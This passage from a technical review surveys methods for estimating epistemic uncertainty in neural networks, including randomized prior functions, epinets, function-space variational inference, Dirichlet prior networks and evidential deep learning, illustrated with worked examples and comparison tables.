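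Sun and colleagues illustrate the dependence on network size with 20 training points from the curve $y = x^3$. The predictions changed drastically with network size under a prior on the weights, whereas the larger networks gave consistent predictions under a prior on the functions.

This criticism partly applies to random priors too, because a randomly initialised network is a draw from a prior on weights. But each draw is an explicit function, so an engineer can plot a few, rescale them if they look implausible, or replace the network with some other random function.

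### Randomized prior functions

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* keeps the ensemble but adds a fixed random function to each member. Training member $k$ takes four steps.

1. Draw a prior function $p_k$, usually a randomly initialised network, and freeze it.
2. Make a perturbed copy of the training data, by adding Gaussian noise to the labels or by bootstrapping.
3. Initialise a second network $f_k$ and train it so that the sum $f_k + p_k$ fits the perturbed data.
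4. Use the sum as the member's prediction.

The members agree where the data determine the sum $f_k + p_k$ and differ elsewhere because their prior functions $p_k$ differ. If every label is zero and there is no perturbation, $f_k$ learns to output $-p_k$ at the training inputs. The sum is then the difference between a random function, $p_k$, and a learned copy of it, $-f_k$, which is the error of a prior-predictor pair before squaring.

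The method has an exact justification for linear models. Let $f_\theta(x) = x^\top\theta$, with a Gaussian prior of mean $\bar\theta$ and variance $\lambda$ on each weight, and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Draw $\tilde\theta$ from the prior, and add fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each label $y_i$ to get $\tilde y_i$. Lemma 3 in the 2018 paper shows that

$$\tilde\theta + \arg\min_\theta \left[\, \sum_{i=1}^n \bigl(\tilde y_i - f_{\tilde\theta}(x_i) - f_\theta(x_i)\bigr)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \right]$$

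is an exact sample from the posterior over the weights. Repeating the procedure with new random draws gives independent samples.

The lemma is easy to check with one weight and one observation. Let the prior mean be 0, let both variances be 1, and let the single observation be $y$ at $x = 1$. Bayes' rule adds the precisions (the reciprocals of the variances), 1 from the prior and 1 from the observation, so the posterior has variance 1/2 and mean $y/2$. The procedure minimises $(\tilde y - \tilde\theta - \theta)^2 + \theta^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\theta = (\tilde y - \tilde\theta)/2$, and adding the frozen part gives

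$$\tilde\theta + \frac{\tilde y - \tilde\theta}{2} = \frac{\tilde y + \tilde\theta}{2} .$$

The sample's mean is $y/2$, because $\tilde y$ averages $y$ and $\tilde\theta$ averages 0. Its variance is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. For example, if $y = 2$ and the random draws are $\tilde y = 2.6$ and $\tilde\theta = -0.4$, the trainable part is 1.5 and the sample is 1.1.

Without the noise on the label, the variance would be only 1/4. Without the penalty on $\theta$, the sample would equal $\tilde y$ and have a variance of 1, as if the prior carried no information at the observed input.

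For a linear model, penalising the distance between the trained weights and a random draw $\tilde\theta$ is equivalent to adding the frozen function. The two methods differ for neural networks, and adding the function worked much better in the paper's reinforcement learning experiments. The paper suggests two reasons. A network has far more weights than outputs, so it makes sense to enforce the prior on the outputs. The starting weights also affect how well gradient descent works, and with a separate prior function they can be chosen to help training.

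An ensemble of ten members requires training ten networks and running twenty at each prediction, which is more computation than an ordinary ensemble of that size needs. Like any small ensemble, it also gives a noisy estimate of the variance. Even in the linear case, where each member is an exact posterior sample, the estimate is correct on average but falls below the posterior variance about 56% of the time, so it is not conservative.

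Randomized prior functions are also exact only for linear models and very wide networks. The Bayesian deep ensembles of He and colleagues are essentially randomized prior functions whose frozen parts have a chosen covariance. At ordinary widths, the prior's scale matters a lot. If it is too small, the result is a plain ensemble. If it is too large, the trainable network has to cancel large random values at every training input. For example, if the prior has a standard deviation of 100 and the labels lie between −1 and 1, cancelling 99% of the prior still leaves an error about as large as the labels.

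### Why some decisions need joint predictions

A classifier may give "rabbit" and "duck" a probability of 0.5 each because a drawing is ambiguous or because it was trained on too few drawings. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) separates these cases by having the network jointly predict the labels that two random people would give the same drawing. If the drawing is ambiguous, the four combinations of labels each have probability 0.25. If the drawing is clear but the network has not learned which animal it shows, the two people will agree, so "rabbit, rabbit" and "duck, duck" each have probability 0.5 and the mixed pairs have probability zero.

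A *joint prediction* assigns a probability to every combination of labels like this, for one input or several. A *marginal prediction* covers one label at a time, and here it is the same for both drawings. The joint prediction shows what effect more data would have. After one person has answered "rabbit", the probability that the next person will say the same is still 0.5 for the ambiguous drawing but 1 for the clear one.

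The usual logarithmic loss distinguishes the two predictions only when there are several labels. If the drawing is clear and ten people all give it the same label, both predictions have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, on a single label. On all ten together, the prediction that treats the drawing as ambiguous has a loss of 6.9, while the one that expects agreement still has a loss of 0.69.

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example in which the difference affects a decision. An agent can choose among many actions. All but one give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The last action either always gives 1 or always gives 0, and the agent doesn't know which. Every action has the same marginal prediction, a 50% chance of a reward, so an agent with only marginal predictions has no reason to try the last one first. But trying it once reveals whether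 it always gives a reward. Over 1,000 rounds, choosing only the other actions earns 500 on average, while trying the last action first, and keeping it only if it gives a reward, earns about 750.

Osband and colleagues generalize this with two theorems. In some decision problems, a model with very small marginal loss leads to actions no better than random guesses. But a sufficiently small joint loss leads to nearly optimal actions in any decision problem of the kind they consider.

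To build a joint prediction from a set of plausible functions, one multiplies the probabilities that each function gives the individual labels, then averages the products over the functions. A marginal prediction or a list of variances is not enough, because both omit the correlations between labels. An ensemble provides plausible functions, but storing and running a hundred copies of a large network is rarely practical.

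### Epinets

The *epinet* is a small network that turns one ordinary network into a large family of plausible functions. It takes a random vector $z$, the *epistemic index*, as an extra input. Each value of $z$ defines one function, much as the number of a member picks out one function in an ensemble. The combined output is

$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma^{L}(\phi(x), z) + \sigma^{P}(\phi(x), z) .$$

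Here $\mu$ is the ordinary *base network*, and $\phi(x)$ denotes its internal features, typically its last hidden layer. The epinet has a learnable part $\sigma^L$, which starts close to zero, and a frozen random part $\sigma^P$. Training the epinet doesn't change the features, because the method blocks its gradients from reaching the base network.

Suppose $z$ has two independent components, each with variance 1, and the frozen part outputs $0.6z_1 + 0.8z_2$ at a training input. The variance of this output over $z$ is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The correct label doesn't depend on $z$, so variation with $z$ raises the training loss, and the learnable part learns to cancel it. If the learnable part outputs $-0.6z_1 - 0.7z_2$, only $0.1z_2$ remains and the variance drops to 0.01. At an unfamiliar input where the frozen part has the same output, the learnable part might output $-0.1z_1$, which leaves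 a variance of 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89.

Theorem 4 in *Epistemic Neural Networks* shows that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, training on single labels can produce good joint predictions. The epinet's predictions converge to the exact posterior as the number of components of $z$ grows, provided that training perturbs the labels by amounts that depend on $z$.

The earlier example with one weight and one observation shows the mechanism. Let $z$ have $D$ components, let the frozen part be $z^\top p$, and let the perturbation of the label be $z^\top c$, where $p$ and $c$ are random vectors of length 1. Minimising the penalised squared error, averaged over $z$, gives the prediction $y/2 + z^\top(p+c)/2$. The mean over $z$ is exactly right, and the variance is

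$$\frac{\lVert p + c\rVert^2}{4} = \frac12 + \frac{p^\top c}{2} .$$

Random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so $p^\top c$ is close to zero and the variance is close to the correct 1/2. With $D = 30$, the relative error is typically about 18%. An ensemble of randomized prior functions would need 61 members to estimate the variance as precisely. This example is a linear model with a single observation, but it helps explain how a small network can match a large ensemble.

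For their image experiments, Osband and colleagues used a 30-component index and attached the epinet to a frozen, pretrained ResNet, a standard image classifier. The epinet's learnable part had one hidden layer of 50 units. They did not perturb the labels, because identical images in such datasets almost always have the same label. The whole model had fewer parameters than two copies of the ResNet, and its joint predictions were better than those of an ensemble of 100 networks. Drawing many functions is fast because the large network runs once per image and only the epinet runs again for each $z$.

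As with the shared encoder of Römer and colleagues, an epinet that receives only features fails to detect unfamiliar images whose features look familiar. For the ImageNet experiment, Osband and colleagues expanded the frozen part with small random convolutional networks that take the image itself as input. The learnable part still receives only features, so it may not cancel all the added variation on the training images.

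The frozen part can also be unsuitable for the task. In *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual random part gives functions that are close to piecewise linear in the features, whereas a drug's binding strength can change abruptly between similar molecules. They therefore train the prior part to imitate random functions from a GP before freezing it. Chemists need joint predictions because they test molecules in batches and want to avoid choosing 25 nearly identical ones that all fail together.

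On synthetic data with 1 to 64 input dimensions, the choice of frozen part made little difference to the marginal loss, but the pretrained one gave the best joint loss. In a simulated search for inhibitors of a cancer-related protein, the pretrained version found an equally strong molecule in a fifth of the rounds that a greedy search needed. The design of both tests favoured the method, because the synthetic labels came from the same kind of random process as the pretraining data, and a similar process supplied the labels for most of the 46,000 molecules in the search. The results still show that checking only marginal predictions can miss a badly chosen prior.

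### Noise contrastive priors

Hafner and colleagues express the prior as invented data. At each training step, their method adds random noise to the inputs in the current batch and trains the model to give a wide distribution at these noisy inputs, while still training it to fit the real labels at the original ones. The method needs neither a frozen network nor an ensemble.

Fitting a model to imaginary data has a precedent in simpler Bayesian models. A common prior for the bias of a coin affects the most probable value just as a few imaginary tosses would, for instance two heads and two tails. Real tosses gradually outweigh the imaginary ones. For a network, imaginary data are easier to specify than beliefs about weights, because inputs and outputs have a clear meaning.

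For a model with a predicted mean and variance, the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln p(y \mid x)\bigr] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{prior}}(\tilde y \mid \tilde x)\,\Vert\, p(\tilde y \mid \tilde x)\bigr)\bigr] ,$$

where $\tilde x$ is the noisy input and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the prior. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* $\mathrm{KL}(a \Vert b)$ measures how badly the distribution $b$ describes draws from $a$. It is zero if they are identical.

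This choice of divergence penalises overconfidence much more than caution. If the prior output has a standard deviation of 1 and the model predicts the same mean, the divergence is about 47 when the model's standard deviation is 0.1, but only 1.8 when it is 10. Hafner and colleagues usually centre the wide prior output on the real label, so that the model learns to be uncertain around a sensible guess.

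The Bayesian version puts a distribution over the last layer's weights and applies the prior only to the uncertainty about the predicted mean, which keeps epistemic uncertainty separate from the predicted noise. The method trains one network, with roughly one extra pass per training step. It can compute the epistemic variance exactly in a single pass, which takes less computation than an ensemble or a prior-predictor pair.

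The noisy inputs all lie fairly close to the data, so Hafner and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that uncertainty near the boundary of the data will spread to everything beyond it. They support this with earlier work and their own experiments, including a one-dimensional problem where labels were available only within two bands. Training started with 10 labels, and more were requested one at a time. The networks without the prior soon overfitted, while those with it continued to improve. But the loss does not control the model far from the data, and the theorem on ReLU networks by Hein and colleagues shows that a network can behave very differently there.

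The noisy inputs also have to fall in useful places. If the original inputs are spread evenly over an interval of length 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, only about 8% of the noisy inputs fall outside the interval. The rest fall among real data, where the two parts of the loss conflict. Adding almost any noise to a photograph moves it outside the region of real photographs, but the result doesn't resemble an unfamiliar photograph, so the method may well share the limits of the noise training by Hein and colleagues.

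If $\gamma$ stays fixed, the method also shares dropout's defect that the estimated uncertainty may not shrink as data accumulates, because the loss consists of averages. Making $\gamma$ inversely proportional to the size of the dataset would avoid this.

### Variational inference over functions

The most direct approach is to choose a prior over functions, such as a GP, and fit a Bayesian neural network to the posterior that follows from it. *Variational inference* turns this into an optimisation. One chooses a family of distributions $q$ that are easy to sample from and searches for the member that maximises

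$$\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\log p(\text{data} \mid f)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) .$$

The first term rewards functions that fit the data, and the second penalises departures from the prior $p$. The standard version compares distributions over weights, but Sun and colleagues compare distributions over functions.

A function has values at infinitely many inputs, so the divergence between two distributions over functions is hard to compute. Sun and colleagues prove that it equals the *supremum* (the least upper bound) of the divergences between the distributions of function values at finite sets of inputs. In practice, they pick a new finite set at each training step, combining some training inputs with random points from the region where predictions will matter. They also tried searching for the set with the largest divergence, but this worked poorly. The sets they found tended to lie close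 to the training data, so the network was not trained to follow the prior elsewhere.

This method trains a network with random weights, usually by adjusting a mean and a variance for each weight, and keeps the prior fixed. The engineer can state beliefs such as smoothness or periodicity through the kernel of the Gaussian process prior. But training is complicated because the density of a network's outputs has no formula, so the procedure has to estimate gradients of probability densities from samples.

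#### The objective can be infinite

Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) found in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* that the divergence is infinite for almost any network with finitely many weights and any GP that has no finite set of basis functions. The objective is then minus infinity for every setting of the variational distribution, so it can't be used to choose between them.

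The simplest example is the model $f(x) = wx$ with a random weight $w$. Its values at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ are $w$ and $2w$, which always lie on one line. A GP that treats the two values as independent spreads over the whole plane and gives that line probability zero. Adding a little independent noise with variance $\varepsilon$ to the model's second value widens the line into a thin band. If $w$ and the GP's values all have variance 1, the divergence then contains the term $-\tfrac12 \ln \varepsilon$. This is 2.3 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 4.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, and it grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. The divergence also becomes infinite for a network with a million weights, but it may take more than a million inputs for this to happen.

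Sun and colleagues had already noted that the divergence might be infinite, and argued that restricting it to finite sets of a fixed size gives a usable objective. They proved that if the set contains all the training inputs, maximising the objective brings $q$ as close as possible to the true posterior at the points in the set. But including every training input is usually impractical, and with smaller sets the penalty for departing from the prior is too weak.

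Burt and colleagues tested the consequences on Bayesian linear regression, where the exact posterior is known and the divergence is finite. With 40 noisy observations and 20 features, the methods that used finite sets overfitted, while using the exact divergence recovered the posterior. Estimating the gradients from samples generally made the match to the posterior worse. Sun and colleagues compensate by increasing the weight of the penalty. The test left out this increase, so it may overstate the problem in their full method.

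The KL divergence is infinite whenever $q$ puts positive probability on a set of functions that has zero probability under the prior, regardless of how good the approximation is. An infinite divergence therefore doesn't mean that networks approximate GPs badly, and some models with finitely many parameters approximate them very well.

#### Making the objective finite

Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, avoid an infinite divergence by defining the prior with random weights in the same architecture as the network being trained. Turning weights into functions can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the divergence between the distributions over functions is at most the divergence between the distributions over weights, which is finite. The shared architecture matters because, as Burt and colleagues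 prove for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the divergence is infinite if the two networks have different widths.

To get a formula, Rudner and colleagues replace the network with a linear approximation around the mean weights $m$:

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; m) + J(x)\,(w - m) ,$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. With Gaussian weights of covariance $S$, the function values are then Gaussian too, with variance $J(x) S J(x)^\top$. At each training step, the method computes the divergence on a few random sets of *context points* and uses the largest value as a rough estimate of the supremum. Choosing context points away from the training data encourages uncertainty there.

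The linear approximation is least accurate where the uncertainty is large. For example, if the output is $w^2$ and $w$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the approximate variance is 0.0400 and the exact variance is 0.0402. If the standard deviation of $w$ is 1, the approximate variance is 4 and the exact variance is 6.

Rudner and colleagues report that their method is more accurate and better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than a wide range of other methods. Cinquin and Bamler (2024) object in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* that Rudner et al.'s prior still comes from weights, so it is as hard to choose as any other weight prior. Rounding errors can also make training unstable, even though the divergence is finite in theory.

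Cinquin and Bamler keep the linear approximation but return to GP priors. They make the divergence finite by adding a small constant to the variances of both distributions at every measured point. In the example with the line, adding 0.01 gives a logarithmic term of about 1.5 instead of infinity, and adding 0.0001 gives about 3.8, so the strength of the penalty depends on the constant. In their experiments, the fitted networks learned the smoothness and periodicity of the GP, and the uncertainty estimates were competitive with those of other Bayesian networks. However, the objective no longer has its usual interpretation as a lower bound on the probability of the data.

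Other researchers replace the divergence with a different measure. *Functional Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) describes work by Tran and co-authors that adjusts a weight prior until its functions resemble those of a GP. They measure the remaining difference by the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that draws from one distribution must be moved to match the other. Two distributions can be close by this measure even if they don't overlap, as with two nearby lines that never touch.

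#### Work from 2025 and 2026

The condition for a finite divergence still constrains new methods. *Approximating Measures on Function Spaces* (2026) gives the general requirement that the approximating family be compatible with the reference distribution. One response is to avoid choosing a family with a fixed set of parameters, as *Near-Optimal Approximations for Bayesian Inference in Function Space* (2025) does by running gradient descent directly on distributions over functions.

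To predict the paths of ships, *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) keeps the ordinary divergence between weight distributions and adds a penalty for functions that depart from the desired behaviour. This is equivalent to multiplying the weight prior by a factor that makes such functions less probable, so the infinite divergence never arises.

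Approximations made for speed can remove the correlations that joint predictions need. *Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference via Gaussian Mixture Approximation* (2025) concerns networks that learn a series of tasks, using the posterior from one task as the prior for the next. The simpler Gaussian method it describes ignores the covariances between different inputs when it computes the divergence penalty. This makes the calculation much easier, but the penalty no longer preserves what the earlier posterior implied about which errors occur together.

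The newest work comes close to randomized prior functions. *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (2026) addresses priors that are easy to sample from but whose densities nobody can compute. It starts from *Matheron's rule*, which turns a draw $f$ from a GP prior into a draw from the posterior by adding a correction:

$$f(x_*) + k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\bigl(y - f(X) - \epsilon\bigr) ,$$

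where $f(X)$ lists the draw's values at the training inputs and $\epsilon$ is random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For the model with one weight and one observation, the rule gives $\tilde\theta + (y - \tilde\theta - \epsilon)/2$, which has the same distribution as the sample from Lemma 3. In both methods, a random function provides the variation and a correction fits it to the data. Randomized prior functions learn the correction by gradient descent, whereas Matheron's rule computes it from covariances.

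### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on whether the task needs only a variance or needs sampled functions. A variance for each input is enough to flag unfamiliar inputs, and a prior-predictor pair can supply it without altering the model in use. Choosing a batch of experiments, or acting on one plausible function at a time, requires samples that are consistent across inputs. For very wide networks, the Bayesian RND of Zanger and colleagues can also provide such samples.

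For a large pretrained model, an epinet is a more practical source of samples than an ensemble, which would require many more networks. Function-space variational inference is most attractive when the user has a specific belief about the function, such as a known period, and can accept a more delicate training procedure. None of the alternatives is guaranteed to give conservative variance. The theorems for randomized prior functions and epinets concern exactness in linear models, a different property that is harder to carry over to real networks.

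| Method | What it provides | Training required | Use with a frozen pretrained model | Theoretical guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-predictor pairs | Variance only | One predictor per pair | Yes, if the training inputs are available | Conservative on average, relative to a GP with the random network's kernel |
| Randomized prior functions | Approximate posterior samples | A full ensemble | Only by training new members on its features | Exact samples for linear-Gaussian models |
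| Epinet | Approximate posterior samples and joint predictions | One small network | Yes | Exact for linear-Gaussian models as the index grows |
| Noise contrastive prior | Variance, with samples through the last layer in the Bayesian version | One network, with an extra pass per step | Only by training a new output layer on its features | None far from the data |
| Function-space variational inference | Approximate posterior samples | One Bayesian network, with a divergence to estimate at each step | Not directly, because the usual versions train the weights | A bound on the probability of the data if the exact divergence is finite, but none on the variance |

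## Networks that output a distribution over predictions

Dirichlet prior networks, which Malinin and Gales proposed in 2018, give a prediction and an uncertainty estimate in a single pass through one network. Unlike the predictors that copy random priors, they learn from the real labels and from extra examples that stand in for unfamiliar inputs.

### Concentration parameters

The distribution is usually a *Dirichlet distribution*, which covers all possible lists of class probabilities. The network outputs its *concentration parameters*, one positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class $c$. Their sum $\alpha_0$ is the *precision*. The mean probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, and a higher precision makes the distribution narrower around this mean.

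With two classes, the parameters (10, 10) and (1, 1) both give a mean of 0.5, but the variance is 0.012 for (10, 10) and 0.083 for (1, 1). The parameters (1, 1) describe an untossed coin for which every probability of heads is equally plausible. Updating (1, 1) on nine heads and nine tails using Bayes' rule gives (10, 10).

If each Dirichlet parameter is the exponential of a logit, the mean equals the softmax output. Adding 2.3 to both logits changes the parameters from (1, 1) to about (10, 10) without changing the mean. The usual logarithmic loss depends only on the mean, so it can't determine the precision, and a Dirichlet prior network needs a different loss.

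### Splitting total uncertainty in two

The total uncertainty about a label is the entropy of the mean prediction, $H[\bar\pi] = -\sum_c \bar\pi_c \ln \bar\pi_c$. Part of this would remain even if the correct class probabilities were known. This part is the *data uncertainty*, and its estimate is the average entropy of the probability lists $\pi$ that the Dirichlet distribution covers. The rest is the *knowledge uncertainty*:

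$$I[y, \pi] = H\bigl[\mathbb{E}[\pi]\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[H[\pi]\bigr] .$$

This difference is the *mutual information* between the label and the class probabilities, which is how much learning the correct probabilities would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average. Both terms have exact formulas for a Dirichlet distribution, so computing them doesn't require sampling.

| Parameters | Total uncertainty | Data uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
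|---|---|---|---|
| (101, 1) | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.004 |
| (10, 10) | 0.693 | 0.669 | 0.024 |
| (1, 1) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |

The same split works for an ensemble, with the members' predictions in place of the Dirichlet distribution. The members differ because their weights differ. A Dirichlet prior network has only one set of weights, so its knowledge uncertainty is whatever it learned to output during training.

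### Sharp and flat targets

The training target is a sharp Dirichlet distribution concentrated on the correct class for familiar inputs, and a flat one, with every parameter equal to 1, for unfamiliar inputs. The loss is the KL divergence between the target and the network's output, averaged over both kinds of input.

The user has to choose how sharp the familiar targets are. Malinin and Gales set the target precision to 100 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for MNIST. The user also has to supply the unfamiliar inputs. For MNIST, they generated artificial images from a simple statistical model of the digits, with its variance increased to push the images away from real ones. For CIFAR-10, they used photographs from CIFAR-100. (Noise contrastive priors also train on artificial unfamiliar inputs.)

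The 2018 loss is flawed when classes overlap. If two classes are equally likely at some familiar input, the target is (101, 1) for half of the training labels there and (1, 101) for the other half. The loss uses the *forward* divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target} \,\Vert\, \text{model})$, which heavily penalises a model that gives little probability to values that are plausible under the target, so the model has to cover both extremes. The loss is lowest at about (0.21, 0.21), a distribution concentrated near 0 and 1. Its knowledge uncertainty is 0.46, more than twice the 0.19 of the flat distribution, so a familiar but ambiguous input looks less familiar than an unfamiliar one.

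Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, solve this by swapping the two arguments of the KL divergence. Minimising the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model} \,\Vert\, \text{target})$, is equivalent to averaging the targets' parameters, which gives (51, 51) in the example. This distribution has the right mean and a knowledge uncertainty of only 0.005.

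The flaw probably explains an odd result in the 2018 paper. Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to MNIST digits, which makes the classes overlap, and tried to distinguish the noisy digits from characters in other alphabets. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.223, far worse than guessing. *Differential entropy*, which measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is, had an AUROC of 0.998. It is highest for the flat distribution, so it still ranks unfamiliar inputs above ambiguous ones when the forward loss has produced parameters like (0.21, 0.21) for the ambiguous inputs.

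Reversing the divergence also improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 14.7% with the forward loss alone, 7.5% with the reverse loss, and 8.0% for an ordinary network. The 2018 paper had avoided most of the forward loss's extra error by adding the usual classification loss.

### Detection depends on the unfamiliar examples

The main experiment in the 2019 paper compared Dirichlet prior networks with an ensemble of five ordinary networks of the same design. The prior network for CIFAR-10 used CIFAR-100 as its unfamiliar training data, and the one for CIFAR-100 used TinyImageNet, which contains small photographs of 200 kinds of object. The table shows the AUROC for telling familiar test images from unfamiliar ones using mutual information. The prior network's scores are averages over five training runs.

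| Familiar data | Unfamiliar test images | Ensemble of 5 | Prior network (reverse loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.895 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.932 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.903 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.789 | 0.848 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.856 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.765 | 0.578 |

The prior network did better than the ensemble in five of the six comparisons, but unlike the ensemble, it was trained on examples of unfamiliar photographs. Even with this training, it did little better than guessing in the last row, where the ensemble was much more accurate. Malinin and Gales attribute the poor result to the classifier's limited accuracy and the choice of unfamiliar training data, not to the loss.

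The loss doesn't constrain the output on inputs that resemble neither training set. Hein and colleagues described how logits grow linearly far from the data. If the parameters are exponentials of logits, this can make the precision grow exponentially, and the estimated knowledge uncertainty would then be almost zero where the network has no data. Random priors need no unfamiliar examples, so using them doesn't require guessing in advance what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

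Choosing the training examples is useful when the threat is known. Malinin and Gales also trained networks on *adversarial* images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction. The targets for these images had the correct class but low precision. They then tested the networks against an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to evade it. On CIFAR-10, after 1,000 steps of optimisation, the attack changed the prediction and escaped detection 25% of the time, compared with 50%, the maximum on this measure, for the other defences. The improvement on CIFAR-100 was smaller.

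### Regression with the Normal-Wishart distribution

For a numerical prediction, the network can output a distribution over Gaussians. *Regression Prior Networks* (Malinin, Chervontsev et al., 2020) uses the *Normal-Wishart distribution*, which is a distribution over a Gaussian's mean and precision matrix (the inverse of its covariance matrix). The network outputs a central value for the mean, a matrix that sets the scale of the precision, and two numbers, $\kappa$ and $\nu$, that control how narrow the distribution is.

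The variance of the mean, or epistemic variance, equals the expected noise variance divided by $\kappa$, so $\kappa$ acts like the number of observations behind the prediction. If the expected noise variance is 4 and $\kappa$ is 100, the epistemic variance is 0.04 and the total variance is 4.04. If $\kappa$ is 0.5 instead, the epistemic variance is 8 and the total is 12.

Training again uses the reverse divergence. The target for a familiar input comes from applying Bayes' rule as if its label had been observed many times. For an unfamiliar input, the target is a broad prior with the mean and spread of all the training labels. A flat prior, like the one used for classes, isn't possible because numerical labels are unbounded.

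Malinin and colleagues tested this on estimating the distance to every point in a photograph. The network for street scenes (KITTI) used indoor scenes (NYU) as its unfamiliar training data, and vice versa. The street network detected photographs of churches and bedrooms better than any other method, but the indoor network was unreliable. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the two tasks interfere with each other because estimating distance relies on local details, while telling datasets apart relies on the whole image.

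The same paper describes *ensemble distribution distillation*, which doesn't need unfamiliar examples for training. It trains an ordinary ensemble, then trains one network to output a Normal-Wishart distribution that fits the members' predictions. In the distance experiments, the distilled network kept most of the ensemble's accuracy, and its knowledge uncertainty was better than the ensemble's at detecting unfamiliar images. The distilled network tended to overestimate how much the members disagreed. Since it learns only from the ensemble, it will probably also be overconfident where the members agree without evidence.

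### Evidential deep learning and the amount of data

*Evidential deep learning*, which Sensoy and co-authors introduced in 2018, also outputs Dirichlet parameters but is trained without unfamiliar examples. As *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) describes it, the network outputs a non-negative amount of "evidence" for each class, and adding 1 gives the concentration parameter, so zero evidence for every class gives a flat distribution. The loss is the average prediction error under the Dirichlet distribution, plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the flat distribution. The *vacuity*, a common uncertainty measure, is the number of classes divided by the precision. It is 1 for concentration parameters (1, 1) and 0.1 for (10, 10).

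Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that minimising such a loss doesn't give a faithful measure of epistemic uncertainty. With squared error and no penalty, the problem takes one line to show. If $\pi$ is the probability of heads and $y$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\pi - y)^2\bigr] = (\bar\pi - y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\pi] .$$

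Any spread in $\pi$ adds to the loss, so the distribution that minimizes the loss has no spread, however many tosses the network has been trained on.

The penalty restores some spread, but the amount depends on $\lambda$ instead of the number of tosses. With a logarithmic loss, the best parameters are $\alpha_c = 1 + p_c/\lambda$, where $p_c$ is the frequency of class $c$. If $\lambda = 0.01$ and half the tosses are heads, the result is (51, 51), the same as for the Dirichlet prior network with the reverse loss. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) explain this match in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, where they prove that several losses with different motivations are equivalent and that their ideal solution for familiar inputs doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

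The table compares this solution with a Bayesian model that starts from (1, 1).

| Tosses, half of them heads | Bayesian parameters | Bayesian variance | Network parameters | Network variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (6, 6) | 0.019 | (51, 51) | 0.0024 |
| 10,000 | (5001, 5001) | 0.000025 | (51, 51) | 0.0024 |

The network is overconfident after 10 tosses and underconfident after 10,000, which is essentially the same defect as dropout's. Dirichlet prior networks, regression prior networks and evidential deep learning have no known guarantee of conservatism. In the first row, the network's variance is only an eighth of the posterior variance, so a general guarantee is unlikely without further conditions.

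For the coin, setting $\lambda$ to one over the number of tosses would give the Bayesian answer. A network that classifies images would need a different value for each input, because the right value depends on how many training examples resemble that input. Charpentier and co-authors' *posterior networks* are meant to estimate this number by multiplying the estimated density of the training data around the input by the size of the dataset. But Shen and colleagues show that their loss is one of the equivalent losses, so it still favours a fixed precision regardless of the density estimate.

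Bengs and colleagues also simulated coin tosses, but these results are weaker evidence than their theorems. With a fair coin and a penalty of 0.1, the entropy of the learned distribution fell from 6.5 bits after 100 tosses to 1.6 bits after 100,000. That is about 1.66 bits for every tenfold increase in data, the rate at which a Bayesian posterior narrows. This rate fits a penalty applied once to the whole dataset, but the loss in the paper applies it once per example. The simulation does show how arbitrary the scale of the learned uncertainty is, because a penalty of 10 with 100,000 tosses gave the same entropy as a penalty of 0.1 with 1,000.

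A better loss may not solve the problem. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) concludes that no loss seems to reward honest reports of epistemic uncertainty in the way that the logarithmic loss rewards honest class probabilities. The training data contain labels but not the correct amount of epistemic uncertainty, so that has to come from a prior.

### Replies and newer work

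Defenders of these methods usually argue that they work in practice. Shen and colleagues partly agree, but argue that the methods succeed at detecting unfamiliar inputs despite measuring uncertainty poorly. That may be enough when the goal is only to flag such inputs. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting measures as relative rather than absolute. A relative measure is enough for a good AUROC, but not for a method that needs an actual variance.

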